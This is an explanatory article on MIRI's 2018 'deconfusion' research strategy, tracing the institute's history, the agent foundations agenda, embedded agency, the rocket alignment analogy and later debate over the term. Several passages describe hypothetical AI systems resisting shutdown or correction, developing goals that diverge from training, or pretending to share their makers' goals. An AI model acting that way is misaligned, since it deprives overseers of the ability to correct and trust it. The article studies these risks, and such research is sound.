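# Deconfusion as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research strategy in 2018

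## MIRI and its research before the 2018 announcement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose mission is to ensure that AI systems smarter than people have a positive impact on the world. On 22 November 2018 it published an account of its strategy, "2018 Update: Our New Research Directions". MIRI argued that researchers understood AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, too poorly to solve it directly. It said the first task was "deconfusion", its word for work that lets people think about a topic without continually talking nonsense by accident. It also announced that from then on it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

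### Basic terms

Alignment researchers usually speak of "agents", systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a paper from the same month as MIRI's update, describes alignment as the problem of creating agents that behave as their user intends. MIRI cared most about the hard cases, where the agent is more capable than the people instructing it.

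Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across all or most fields at human level or above. Nobody had built one by 2018. The best-known success of the time, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, had beaten the world's top Go players but could do nothing else.

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, as opposed to safer. The distinction is not always clear, because a better theory of how to reason could do both.

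Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks. A network is in effect a huge formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training program measures how wrong the network's answers are, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats the process many times. Engineers choose the measure of error, but they do not write the rules the finished network follows and usually cannot work them out from the parameters. In 2018, MIRI thought that an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align in practice.

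### From outreach to mathematics

According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned to AI safety, working on what it called "the Friendly AI problem". From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in reasoning better and in reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). It also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference.

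According to its *2013 in Review*, MIRI provisionally decided to do less outreach in mid-2012, when it entered talks with Singularity University, which had offered to take over the Summit. The sale closed that December. MIRI also spun out its rationality training to a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and took its present name. In April 2013 it published *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, which planned less public outreach and put mathematics first in its remaining work.

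MIRI's reasons for focusing on mathematical research were largely practical. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and two university centres with more prestige, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, had begun to do that work. Good strategic research on AI risk was hard to buy because few people could do it, but a well-defined mathematical problem might interest a mathematician who shared none of MIRI's worries. MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. Workshops also cost only about $5,000 each, and the first, with four participants, had already produced a new probabilistic logic.

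The 2013 plan also contains an early form of the deconfusion idea. MIRI divided its open problems into "math problems", which someone could already state crisply, and "philosophy problems", which no one yet could. How to extrapolate human values was a philosophy problem. One of the math problems was the "Löbian obstacle", which is that a system that relies on formal proof cannot prove its own reasoning consistent, and so has trouble establishing that it can trust a successor that reasons in the same way. MIRI hoped to turn all the philosophy problems into math problems eventually, as Claude Shannon had done for information and Andrey Kolmogorov for complexity. In 2013 it gave priority to the problems it could already state, because they were easier to fund and to interest academics in, but by 2018 its main work was finding out how to state the problem.

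### The 2014 agenda

MIRI released its first technical agenda on 23 December 2014, with a post titled *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The agenda (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) was originally called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". MIRI later renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations" became the usual name for the whole line of work. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct it, since its first version will contain mistakes. Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director by the time of the 2018 update.

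Under these questions they placed six research topics:

- Realistic world-models: how can an agent learn about a world of which it is itself a part?
- Decision theory: what makes an action the best one available, for instance when the agent faces an exact copy of itself, which is bound to do whatever it does?
- Logical uncertainty: how should a reasoner assign probabilities to facts that it could work out in principle but has not, such as where a ball will leave a machine whose every part it knows?
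- Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge: how can an agent trust a successor that is smarter than itself and whose actions it therefore cannot predict in detail?
- Corrigibility: how can designers build an agent that has no incentive to resist correction or shutdown?
- Value learning: how can a system learn what its operators want from examples, when any set of examples leaves something out?

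Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting with theory, before any system smarter than its designers existed, because testing alone could not justify trust in such a system. They cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that searches for designs by varying and selecting candidates, to produce an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. Besides good test results, Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact statement of the problem that the system should solve and an explanation of why that particular system would solve it. The explanation had to wait until there was a system to examine, but work on the statement could begin at once.

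Soares and Fallenstein wanted foundations for general intelligence like those Claude Shannon gave computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from a position. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that lays out every possible move and reply as a tree and works backwards from the ends of the games. No computer can build the full tree, but the idea shows what a practical chess program should approximate.

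MIRI's researchers granted that such foundations might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind, aligned or not, but argued that the theory would help alignment far more. They thought engineers might well build superintelligence without understanding their own methods, but would probably be unable to align it. The whole case for the agenda depends on this claim, which had been argued for but not tested in 2014.

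### Embedded agency

By 2018 MIRI described much of this work as the study of embedded agency, which concerns reasoners that are part of the world they reason about and smaller than it. *Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), is the fullest introduction. MIRI recommended an earlier version of it in the 2018 update.

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, his mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain. Standard theories of rational action suit him well because he can list all the possible worlds, give each a probability, rule out those that his observations contradict and choose the action with the best expected result. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. A complete model of that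 world would include a complete model of Emmy, so it would have to be at least as big as she is. As they put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." She cannot store even one full hypothesis about her world, let alone a list of them.

Even with a bigger memory, a mapmaker could not always draw an accurate map. Suppose she wants to map the final route of a road still under construction, and the builders will look at her map and then choose a different route. However clever she is, her map will be wrong, because it affects the route it describes. One known way around this problem is to answer in probabilities, as a rock-paper-scissors player does by choosing each move a third of the time. MIRI researchers had developed a general version of this approach, called "reflective oracles", but it requires agents with unlimited processing power, which brings back much of the original difficulty.

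Demski and Garrabrant call embedded agency largely a reworking of the 2014 agenda, with more emphasis on curiosity and less on a list of tools for safety. They worry that the people building a future AI system may still be working with concepts that fit Alexei, their example of an agent separate from its environment. They do not expect the system to cause a disaster because it is, say, bad at reasoning about its own hypothetical actions. They leave aside the long argument over whether its builders will need better concepts, but note that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without any of these concepts.

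### The change of course in 2017

Agent foundations was MIRI's only research agenda until July 2016, when MIRI announced another, "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems", about systems that learn. MIRI planned to spend about half its time on the new agenda. A year later, two of the four people who wrote it, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, had left. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked a shift in research priorities to their departure and to the arrival of four new full-time researchers.

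The larger change came in April 2017, when MIRI published *2017 Updates and Strategy*. Senior staff had concluded that AGI might come sooner than they had thought. They cited the money and talent flowing into AI, clearer signs of profit, the open pursuit of AGI by leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI, and the success of AlphaGo. Within a few months, AlphaGo had gone from losing to the weakest human professionals to dominating the best, using fairly general methods and large amounts of computing power. This suggested to MIRI that existing AI might need fewer new ideas than it had thought to match human ability in other fields.

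MIRI reported that its researchers had no consensus on when AGI would arrive, but that on average they thought AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate still gave medium-to-high probability to a world without AGI in 2035. In October Yudkowsky published *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, an essay opposing the view that AGI was too far off for useful work to begin.

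MIRI responded by starting a new, exploratory line of research alongside agent foundations. It did not know how much this work might also help capabilities research, so it planned to keep the work private at least until late 2017 and then reconsider. Secrecy would lower the risk of bringing AGI closer and spare researchers from weighing the dangers of every new result. MIRI warned that it would have fewer public results. Soares, who had rated its 2016 progress on logical uncertainty and related questions at five on a scale from one to five, predicted a two for 2017.

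The new work also changed whom MIRI wanted to hire. Until then, it had known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. Now it wanted software engineers who could build things and use them to test ideas. In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) introduced its first engineering hires, including Jesse Liptrap, formerly of Google, and Nick Tarleton, formerly of the search startup Quixey, and set a goal of adding around ten research staff in two years. The fundraiser raised about $2.5 million from 358 donors, according to the final count on MIRI's site. A year later, MIRI (2018) put its spending at about $3.5 million, up from $2.1 million in 2017, though its research staff had so far grown by only two. Agent foundations research continued, but MIRI hired for it more slowly.

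### The 2018 update as a document

The November 2018 update explaining the strategy carries Soares's byline, but MIRI describes it in the first footnote as an "amalgam" by a variety of staff. Soares endorsed the whole text, supplied many of its themes and wrote a fair share of the words. "I" in the text therefore means Soares, while "we" means MIRI, though its researchers did not agree on everything and openly differed on how soon AGI might arrive.

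The document's four parts cover the research, the case for deconfusion, the policy of keeping results private, and an appeal for recruits. The appeal affects how to read the other three parts, because MIRI was addressing engineers it hoped to hire and, as one would expect, described its own prospects enthusiastically.

MIRI also said explicitly that it was doing research, not outreach. It was no longer trying to persuade the machine-learning field to take AGI safety seriously, or to build a field of its own. It still saw some value in such efforts, and admitted that it had done far more of them than a typical mathematics group. But it believed that most AGI safety work already aimed at influence, including technical projects that researchers had chosen partly to draw in others. It gave no figures to support this. It thought its own advantage lay elsewhere, and had proposed a similar division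 of labour in 2013, when it left public outreach to Oxford and Cambridge. Soares also argued from history that small groups often reach conceptual clarity first, and that their ideas spread quickly once they make sense.

MIRI still had some contact with newcomers. MIRI and CFAR were running four-and-a-half-day workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, open only to people a MIRI recruiter thought were probably good enough to hire. In the summer of 2018, MIRI also took six interns and thirty summer fellows.

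MIRI named three other teams dedicated to technical alignment: the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It recommended all three to job-seekers and singled out Paul Christiano of OpenAI as a researcher who, like MIRI, was working directly on the core problems.

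## How MIRI explained deconfusion: infinity and early talk about AI risk

In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares wrote that deconfusion means, roughly, getting to the point where one can think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He warned that the full idea is hard to get across, so he relied mostly on examples.

Nonsense is different from error. Someone who says that Jupiter has two moons is making an error, which a telescope will show. But no calculation could settle an argument about what remains after taking infinity away from infinity, because nobody has said what the subtraction means. Soares never defines "nonsense", but he describes his own childhood thoughts about infinity as "rearranged confusion", which fits this reading. The suspicion that some arguments never end because nobody in them is saying anything is much older than MIRI. Parker, in *Philosophical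 Method and Galileo’s Paradox of Infinity*, recalls that people once explained philosophy's supposed lack of progress this way, following Wittgenstein and the logical positivists, who held that metaphysical disputes were meaningless or merely about words. Soares is more hopeful than they were, because he thinks the topic is real and that somebody can supply the missing concept.

The speaker talks nonsense "accidentally", without noticing it, because the grammar is fine, the words are familiar, and each step copies a rule that works elsewhere. Sometimes a word also changes meaning partway through an argument, and each line can still look sound. One reader of the update found a possible case in MIRI's own use of "optimization". In machine learning, the word means finding the inputs that make some function as large or as small as possible, but MIRI also used it for an agent steering the world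 towards what it wants.

Confusion is also relative to a topic. Even a talented person can reason well about ordinary numbers and talk nonsense about infinite ones. Soares said that he was never as good a mathematician as the best of 1700, but that at 20 he could think about infinity more coherently than they had, because he could learn from textbooks the concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

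### Infinity

At the age of ten, Soares wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides of the equation. Written out, the puzzle is short:

8 + ∞ = ∞

8 + ∞ − ∞ = ∞ − ∞

8 = 0

Starting with 5 would give 5 = 0, and therefore 5 = 8. Each step looks valid, because an endless collection is still endless after eight more things are added, and algebra allows subtracting the same amount from both sides of an equation. A child who sees the result knows that something has gone wrong but can't tell which step is at fault, because the symbol ∞ has no definition.

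In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor defined two collections as having the same size if one can pair off their members so that every member of each has exactly one partner in the other. For finite collections, this agrees with counting. For example, a host who sees one guest in every chair and nobody standing knows that there are as many guests as chairs. Pairing also works for infinite collections because, unlike counting, it does not require reaching the end.

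Suppose we add eight new objects, A to H, to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can pair A to H with the whole numbers 1 to 8, then pair 1 with 9, 2 with 10, and in general *n* with *n* + 8. Everything in the enlarged collection then has its own partner, and no whole number is left over. The enlarged collection is therefore the same size as the whole numbers alone, so the first line of the puzzle is true and has a definite meaning.

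The error is in the second line, where the child subtracts infinity from infinity. Subtracting means removing a collection of a given size and seeing how much remains. Removing all the whole numbers from the whole numbers leaves nothing, removing 9, 10, 11 and so on leaves eight numbers, and removing the even numbers leaves infinitely many odd ones. The three removed collections are the same size, because each whole number *n* can be paired with *n*, with *n* + 8 or with 2*n*, yet the remainders differ. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single answer, so the child's subtraction is invalid and the contradiction disappears.

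Mathematicians could replace the question of what infinity minus infinity equals with the question of whether the members of two infinite collections can be paired off. Cantor proved the surprising result that the whole numbers cannot be paired off with the endless decimals between 0 and 1. Given any list that matches one decimal to each whole number, one can construct a new decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first entry, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second, and so on. (Using only 4s and 5s ensures that the new decimal is not just another way of writing a number on the list.) The new decimal differs from every entry, so the list was incomplete. Some infinite collections are therefore larger than others, a claim nobody could have stated precisely before collections were compared this way.

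The example illustrates well what MIRI hoped to do, but the history is less tidy than Soares's version. He wrote that the thoughts of even the best mathematicians of 1700 were made of rearranged confusion. But Galileo had already identified the difficulty in 1638. There seem to be fewer square numbers than whole numbers, since most whole numbers are not squares, yet every whole number has exactly one square. He concluded that "more", "less" and "equal" do not apply to infinite quantities. This conclusion made sense, though it avoided the problem and gave him nothing to build on.

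Galileo had found a conflict between two principles that both hold for finite collections: collections that pair off exactly are equal, and a whole is larger than any of its parts. Cantor kept the first and gave up the second, a result that Bertrand Russell admitted was "shocking to common sense". The philosopher Mancosu, in *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers* (2009), asked whether Cantor's choice was inevitable. Mathematicians have since built a theory of "numerosities" that keeps the second principle instead. *Galileo's paradox and numerosities* explains that the theory assigns the whole numbers an infinite number, α, that obeys the normal rules of arithmetic, and assigns the squares the whole-number part of √α, which is smaller. This reverses the answer to Soares's childhood puzzle. Adding eight objects gives α + 8, which is larger than α, so the subtraction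 is legal and the first line is false.

One drawback of numerosities is that they depend on a choice among many ultrafilters. An ultrafilter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity*, can be thought of as fixing which sets of numbers count as "large". But the theory may suit some purposes better than Cantor's, such as probability over infinite domains, which *Counting Infinities* (2014) mentions. In a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, standard probability theory cannot give each ticket an equal chance, because the chances would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were any larger. With α tickets, each can have a chance of 1/α.

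As Soares said, a precise definition can turn an endless puzzle into a question with an answer. But more than one definition may do this, and a definition that removes the contradiction may still describe a concept that doesn't suit the job.

### Talk about AI risk in 1998

Soares's other example is closer to MIRI's own work. In 1998, according to MIRI, conversations about AI risk and the technological singularity (the idea that smarter-than-human machines would transform the world abruptly) often went in circles. Even people who later became serious thinkers about the subject, including Yudkowsky and his colleague Anna Salamon, said things that sounded confused to Soares in 2018. He listed five remarks of this kind without explaining what was wrong with them. The usual replies are not hard to supply:

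- *Isn't intelligence an incoherent concept?* The worry requires only a machine that is better than people at getting what it aims for in most fields, whatever one calls that ability.
- *The economy is already superintelligent.* An economy can do far more than any one person, but it runs on human minds and does not plan towards a single goal, so its record says little about a machine that would.
- *An AI smart enough to kill us would also be smart enough to see that this isn't good.* Knowing what people consider good is different from caring about it. MIRI's own founders had begun with the same assumption.
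- *People are Turing-complete, so nothing can be dangerously smarter.* "Turing-complete" means able to carry out any computation, given enough time and paper. But speed matters. Someone working through a modern chess program by hand might not live to make the first move.
- *We could just unplug it.* A capable system with a goal has a reason to prevent this, which is why the 2014 agenda included corrigibility.

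The remark about Turing-completeness resembles the infinity puzzle, because it applies a concept from computing theory to a question about danger that the concept doesn't settle. But "We could just unplug it" is a clear claim, probably true of some systems and false of others. And philosophers have long disagreed over whether a mind that truly sees an act to be wrong must have some motive not to do it, so it would be a stretch to call one side of that dispute nonsense. Some of what Soares counts as deconfusion here looks more like the ordinary work of finding better arguments.

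By 2018, Soares wrote, a 14-year-old could skip all that incoherence by reading *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He also claimed that machine-learning scientists more widely began to take AI risk seriously only after the main people raising the concern had become clear enough about it. In his view, campaigning earlier would have done little good, because good scientists can recognize nonsense and are right to avoid it.

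The timing fits, but machine learning was also advancing quickly in those years, and that progress may have started to worry scientists whether or not the arguments had improved. Soares quotes no conversation from 1998 and names no scientist persuaded by the clearer arguments, so his account is an informed insider's impression.

### Faraday, Maxwell and Archimedes

Soares believed that the same thing had happened many times in the history of science. A few people have mostly correct intuitions for a long time but cannot pass them on. Someone then makes the intuitions precise, correcting them along the way. Other people can now learn the ideas without the same talent, and the field starts to build on them quickly.

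MIRI's main example is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many effects, guided by an intuition that he could express only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and, as Soares tells it, condensed those pages into three lines. (Maxwell's 1865 paper in fact had twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside reduced them some twenty years later to the four that students now learn.) MIRI also cited Faraday's notebooks to argue against publishing half-formed ideas. Its second example is Archimedes, who managed to do useful work in both integral and differential calculus nearly two thousand years before people could simply teach calculus to one another.

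Soares chose these cases knowing how they ended. The update doesn't count the intuitions that stayed vague, or that became precise but proved useless, so it can't be used to estimate the odds that a new attempt will succeed. Archimedes is also an awkward example for MIRI, which thought it was in a hurry, because his intuitions waited two thousand years for someone to make them precise. Having good intuitions is therefore weak evidence that they will be made precise soon.

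A footnote adds more examples, including Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis (the theory behind calculus) and the slow acceptance of complex numbers. Both partly conflict with the order of events that Soares describes, because much of the building came before the concepts were clear. Physicists and astronomers had relied on calculus for more than a century before Cauchy made its foundations more rigorous in the 1820s, and mathematicians calculated with complex numbers long before they felt comfortable with them. Soares could reply that AI researchers cannot safely work in that order, because a misaligned AGI might kill everyone, whereas a muddled proof in 1750 hurt nobody. That may well be right, but it is an argument about the stakes, and the history does not support it.

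Others have since argued over the same kind of evidence. Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that he found it hard to think how experiments would be relevant to his theoretical work. An anonymous commenter replied that people hear only about the elegant mathematics that later proved useful, and that the vast majority of pure mathematics will never be useful. Another commenter, aysja, defended the record of thinking from first principles, citing Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja granted the selection effect but said that most experiments also come to nothing, and that a rare success can be worth many failures. The anonymous commenter answered that the famous theories succeeded only because scientists then tested them against observations.

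Aysja's point about the value of rare successes seems right to the extent that MIRI needed only a chance of success, and Soares himself called the new work "blue sky" research. But the objection about testing is still valid, because in 2018 nobody could experiment on an AGI the way Faraday experimented with magnets and coils to find his mistakes. MIRI's new programme at least partly answered this objection, since it included building software to test its researchers' intuitions.

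### How much MIRI's case depends on the concept

Salamon, who was president of CFAR and sat on MIRI's board, said in the update that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her "as mostly inane". Her example was logical induction, MIRI's 2016 theory of how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. It involved only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering, yet MIRI was very excited about it and anxiously checked that it was not dangerous before releasing it. With the concept, she thought MIRI was taking "a straight shot" at the critical problem and had a fighting chance.

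Soares agreed that MIRI's strategy makes little sense without the idea. Her remark shows how much MIRI's strategy depends on this one concept, though a board member's praise is not independent evidence. A reader who doubts that deconfusion is a real and recognisable kind of progress has little other reason to value the work. MIRI admitted that such progress was hard to see. For the time being, people had to detect it mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

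Altair and Elizabeth discussed how to tell whether a confusion has been resolved in a dialogue about chaos theory. Researchers had the equations of the Lorenz system, a simple model that behaves unpredictably, quite early on, but they were puzzled by why its behaviour looked so strange. Altair wanted to know whether the concept of chaos had then improved weather forecasts, or whether running the equations had done so. One suggestion in the dialogue was that people will generally agree on whether a framework has resolved their confusion, both in chaos theory and in agent foundations. Agreement is a weak test, especially in a small group whose members share the same training and hopes.

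### Adam Shimi's analysis and the dispute over applications

The discussion forum LessWrong has a page of posts titled *Deconfusion*, and the first post listed is a June 2021 analysis by the alignment researcher Adam Shimi. Shimi had written a doctoral thesis on the theory of distributed computing that mostly clarified how an existing formalism related to the models other researchers used. His advisers were curious, but nobody knew quite what to do with it. He later decided that the thesis had been deconfusion, though he had read the 2018 update several times without noticing the connection.

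Shimi defined deconfusion as dissolving confusion by reducing the object of thought to better-understood ideas, "with an application in mind". He was interested in cases where no adequate textbook exists, and excluded the confusion of a student who only needs to read the textbook. In the cases that interested him, a researcher might produce a definition that people can use immediately (which Shimi called a "handle"), a set of basic terms for building such definitions, or a link to another field where researchers already understand something similar.

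He thought people were wrong to equate deconfusion with fundamental theory or with explaining existing results more clearly. In his view, researchers working on present-day AI systems needed it too, and it did not always have to end in mathematics.

Some early readers objected to the words about an application, saying that some deconfusion has none. Shimi answered that anything could count as an application, including curiosity. He meant only that people always clarify an idea for some reason, and that the reason determines what counts as success. A commenter replied that this kind of research often starts when somebody notices people using a word in conflicting ways, with no particular use in mind. The commenter also proposed a stricter test. A fully deconfused concept, on this view, will have a natural formal statement, and producing one shows whether researchers understand the concept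 as well as they think. Shimi accepted nearly all of this, but maintained that an informal clarification can be enough for some purposes, particularly in a field as young as alignment.

The remaining disagreement is fairly small, and the infinity example supports Shimi on the part that matters. Cantor's sizes and numerosities are both fully formal, so both pass the commenter's test. The choice between them depends on whether one wants to compare sets in general or run a fair lottery on the whole numbers. If alignment is similar, MIRI could reach a precise concept of optimization, for example, and still need to ask whether it was the one engineers required.

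Shimi originally called his post "Deconfusing 'Deconfusion'", but after talking with Soares he agreed that it fell short of that title because it had not yet made deconfusion any easier to do.

### The word in 2025 and 2026

The term has stayed in use since the strategy document introduced it. In March 2021, Demski wrote *Deconfusion*, a short entry for the Alignment Forum that gave the term two senses. The narrow sense is the branch of alignment research that MIRI had described, and the broad one covers any subject. LessWrong's version of the entry, last edited in May 2026, keeps both senses and quotes Soares's sentence as the definition. The posts filed there from 2025 include one on the words "AI" and "evolution" and another on deceptive alignment, the worry that an AI system might only pretend to share its makers' goals.

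Researchers in agent foundations still use the narrow sense. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, describes Demski's approach as mainly "deconfusion research" on concepts such as agency, optimization and trust. His current aim is to find out when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and he hopes the work will eventually yield advice for engineers, including those who build language models. *Deconfusion*, an entry in the wiki of the research group Dovetail, calls becoming less confused one of the main goals of agent foundations and contrasts it with research towards practical application. According to the entry, researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal definitions should exist but have not yet found them.

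Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI, also used "deconfusion" as a label for an earlier period of MIRI's research in *What just happened?* (August 2026). He said this research began with the question of what people still couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler. He contrasted it with a later style of alignment work, which researchers justified by its expected consequences and which he thought did a lot to advance AI capabilities.

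The most direct criticism has come from inside agent foundations. *We are confused about agency*, an essay from early 2026, calls its title a slogan that marks membership of the research culture around MIRI. The essay objects that statistics, economics, game theory and other fields already share many concepts for describing agents, and it puts the probability that "confused" is the wrong description at about 65%. Agency may be more like biological life, with some general principles and many separate mechanisms, in which case there is no single elegant theory to find. The essay favors naming particular confusions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it, and says that AI safety needs something "more like deconfusion about a specific agent".

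One reply compared the present with physics before Einstein, when physicists had many working equations involving space and time but lacked the right concepts. Another noted that biologists before Darwin knew a great deal about living things. These comparisons show that a field can be productive and confused at once, but not that this is true of the study of agency. People who expect a unified theory and people who don't can each cite a science whose history fits their view.

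Eight years after MIRI's update, some researchers do similar work without calling it deconfusion. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three concepts that the machine-learning literature calls "AI alignment". They argue that a measure that promotes alignment in one sense can work against it in another, and they ask researchers to use more specific terms.

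## Why MIRI thought alignment could not be solved directly: the rocket analogy

In October 2018, a month before the strategy update, MIRI published "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky. Its characters live in a world with aeroplanes but without calculus or Newton's laws, where people still think the Sun circles the Earth. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, also abbreviated MIRI. She tries to explain to a sceptic named Alfonso why people who want to reach the Moon should study imaginary cannonballs.

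Alfonso has read in the news that "spaceplanes" might attack cities, or that evil spirits might take them over. These stand for popular fears that bad people will use AI or that it will turn malevolent. Beth has a more basic worry, that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in the sky. It hardly matters whether Google, the US government or North Korea launches the rocket, because it will miss the Moon if they point its nose there. The rocket stands for a very capable AI system, the Moon for the outcome its makers want, and pointing the nose for the obvious method of training the system to pursue that outcome.

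Alfonso makes several sensible suggestions, and most of them have a counterpart in AI safety. Fins that steady a plane in high winds are like work on making present AI systems more reliable. Beth is glad that someone does this work but considers it a different job. A detailed map of the Moon would help a pilot choose a crater, just as a detailed account of human values would help someone choose a goal for an AI, but the map is no use to people who cannot hit the Moon at all. Alfonso's favourite plan is to keep the Moon in view and steer, which is like hoping that engineers can correct an AI system's mistakes as they appear. Beth suspects that the fins will stop working high up, where a rocket on a good course can still make small corrections but one badly off course cannot turn round. In the case of AI, MIRI feared that a sufficiently capable system would have reasons to prevent engineers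 from correcting it.

Beth's research looks useless to Alfonso. In the "tiling positions" problem, she asks how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth and returning to its starting point, assuming a perfectly round planet with no air. She knows that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon, but people have aimed cannons for centuries and have good mathematics for it, so the question is precise enough to answer. Anyone who could plot a Moon landing would find the problem easy, and she is alarmed that nobody can solve it. The name is a play on "tiling agents", MIRI's term for agents that build successors with the same goals. The Löbian obstacle arises in the study of such agents. Beth's other project, "logical undiscreteness", is the invention of calculus under another name and stands for logical uncertainty.

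Alfonso accuses Beth of wanting mathematical certainty about a messy world. She denies it, because a theorem about a rocket in a vacuum guarantees nothing about a real one. She puts the present chance of success at about zero and wants to raise it. She also gives about zero to any plan that has many plausible parts and that nobody has managed to refute. Even an idea that seems thoroughly understood gets perhaps 85%. These estimates reflect much of MIRI's pessimism, since a promising but vague idea is given almost no chance of working.

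The dialogue explains MIRI's view well but is not evidence for it. Readers already know that Newton was right, so Beth is bound to win the argument. A sceptic could set a similar dialogue in 1900 and have a mathematician tell the Wright brothers to wait for a theory of turbulence. Yudkowsky also leaves out why trial and error would not be enough. Engineers whose rocket misses the Moon can build another, but MIRI believed that people might not get a second chance with a misaligned AGI. The Moon is also much easier to specify as a target than what people want. An earlier essay version of the analogy, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, treats choosing a landing site as a separate problem from getting there.

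### The argument in the 2018 update

In the update, Soares made the same case without rockets. It comes down to five steps:

1. A smarter-than-human AI would bring enormous optimization to bear on real problems, meaning a very powerful search for whatever best achieves some goal. The more powerful the search, the more precisely someone has to aim it.
2. Today's concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" are too vague to allow that precision, even in the hands of researchers who care a lot about safety.
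3. Researchers can reach AGI without better concepts, by making many small changes and keeping those that work.
4. AGI may therefore arrive before anyone can aim it.
5. Someone must first work out how to state the alignment problem precisely, and should start early, because some confusions can be cleared up only after others have been.

Soares based the second step partly on his own experience. He wrote that if someone pressed him to explain the two words, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. This admission is weak evidence, because people can use a concept successfully before anyone defines it properly, as physicists did with calculus.

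Soares's better evidence is a puzzle about game-playing programs. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo both search for winning moves better than any person does. But nobody needs to worry that they will take over the world, even on an absurdly large computer, because they reason only about a board game. He inferred that some difficulties of alignment appear only when a system is "reasoning about the real world", and then asked what that phrase means.

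Reasoning about the real world can't require that reality itself be literally among the possibilities a system considers, because ancient people reasoned well about their surroundings without any idea that physical equations describe the universe. It may instead require a small internal model of the whole of reality. But Soares could not say why a hunter-gatherer's badly wrong picture of a forest full of spirits should count as such a model when an accurate model of a chessboard does not. He thought his questions were probably confused too, and gave them only to show roughly where the trouble was. If he was right, part of the alignment problem depends on a distinction that people recognize in easy cases but can't define in general, so an engineer would have no way to check whether a new system had crossed it.

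The example for the third step is evolution, which produced human intelligence without a model to guide it, because the genes that spread best persisted. Soares also used evolution as a warning. It selected people for passing on their genes, but people pursue things that were only correlated with this in the past, and they now eat ice cream, play video games and use birth control. Soares feared that long training by gradient descent might likewise produce a system whose goals differed from the ones its makers had trained it for.

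The example of evolution convincingly shows that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it, but it is a weaker guide to what AI developers will get. Developers can inspect a half-trained system, add examples of the behaviour they want and stop when something looks odd, none of which evolution could do. How much these advantages help depends on how well developers can tell a good result from a bad one.

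MIRI also saw that its argument depended on timing. If deep learning (the use of large neural networks) was already close to AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to those networks. Many of its staff thought it at least plausible that deep learning was this close. Yet in the same document, MIRI said that it was not particularly focused on deep neural networks, and one of its aims was to find a replacement for gradient descent.

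### The definitions of 2019

Seven months later, five researchers working with MIRI's support restated the evolution argument using defined terms. Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans or actions, for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search, so it is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works inside, so its outward behaviour cannot settle the question.

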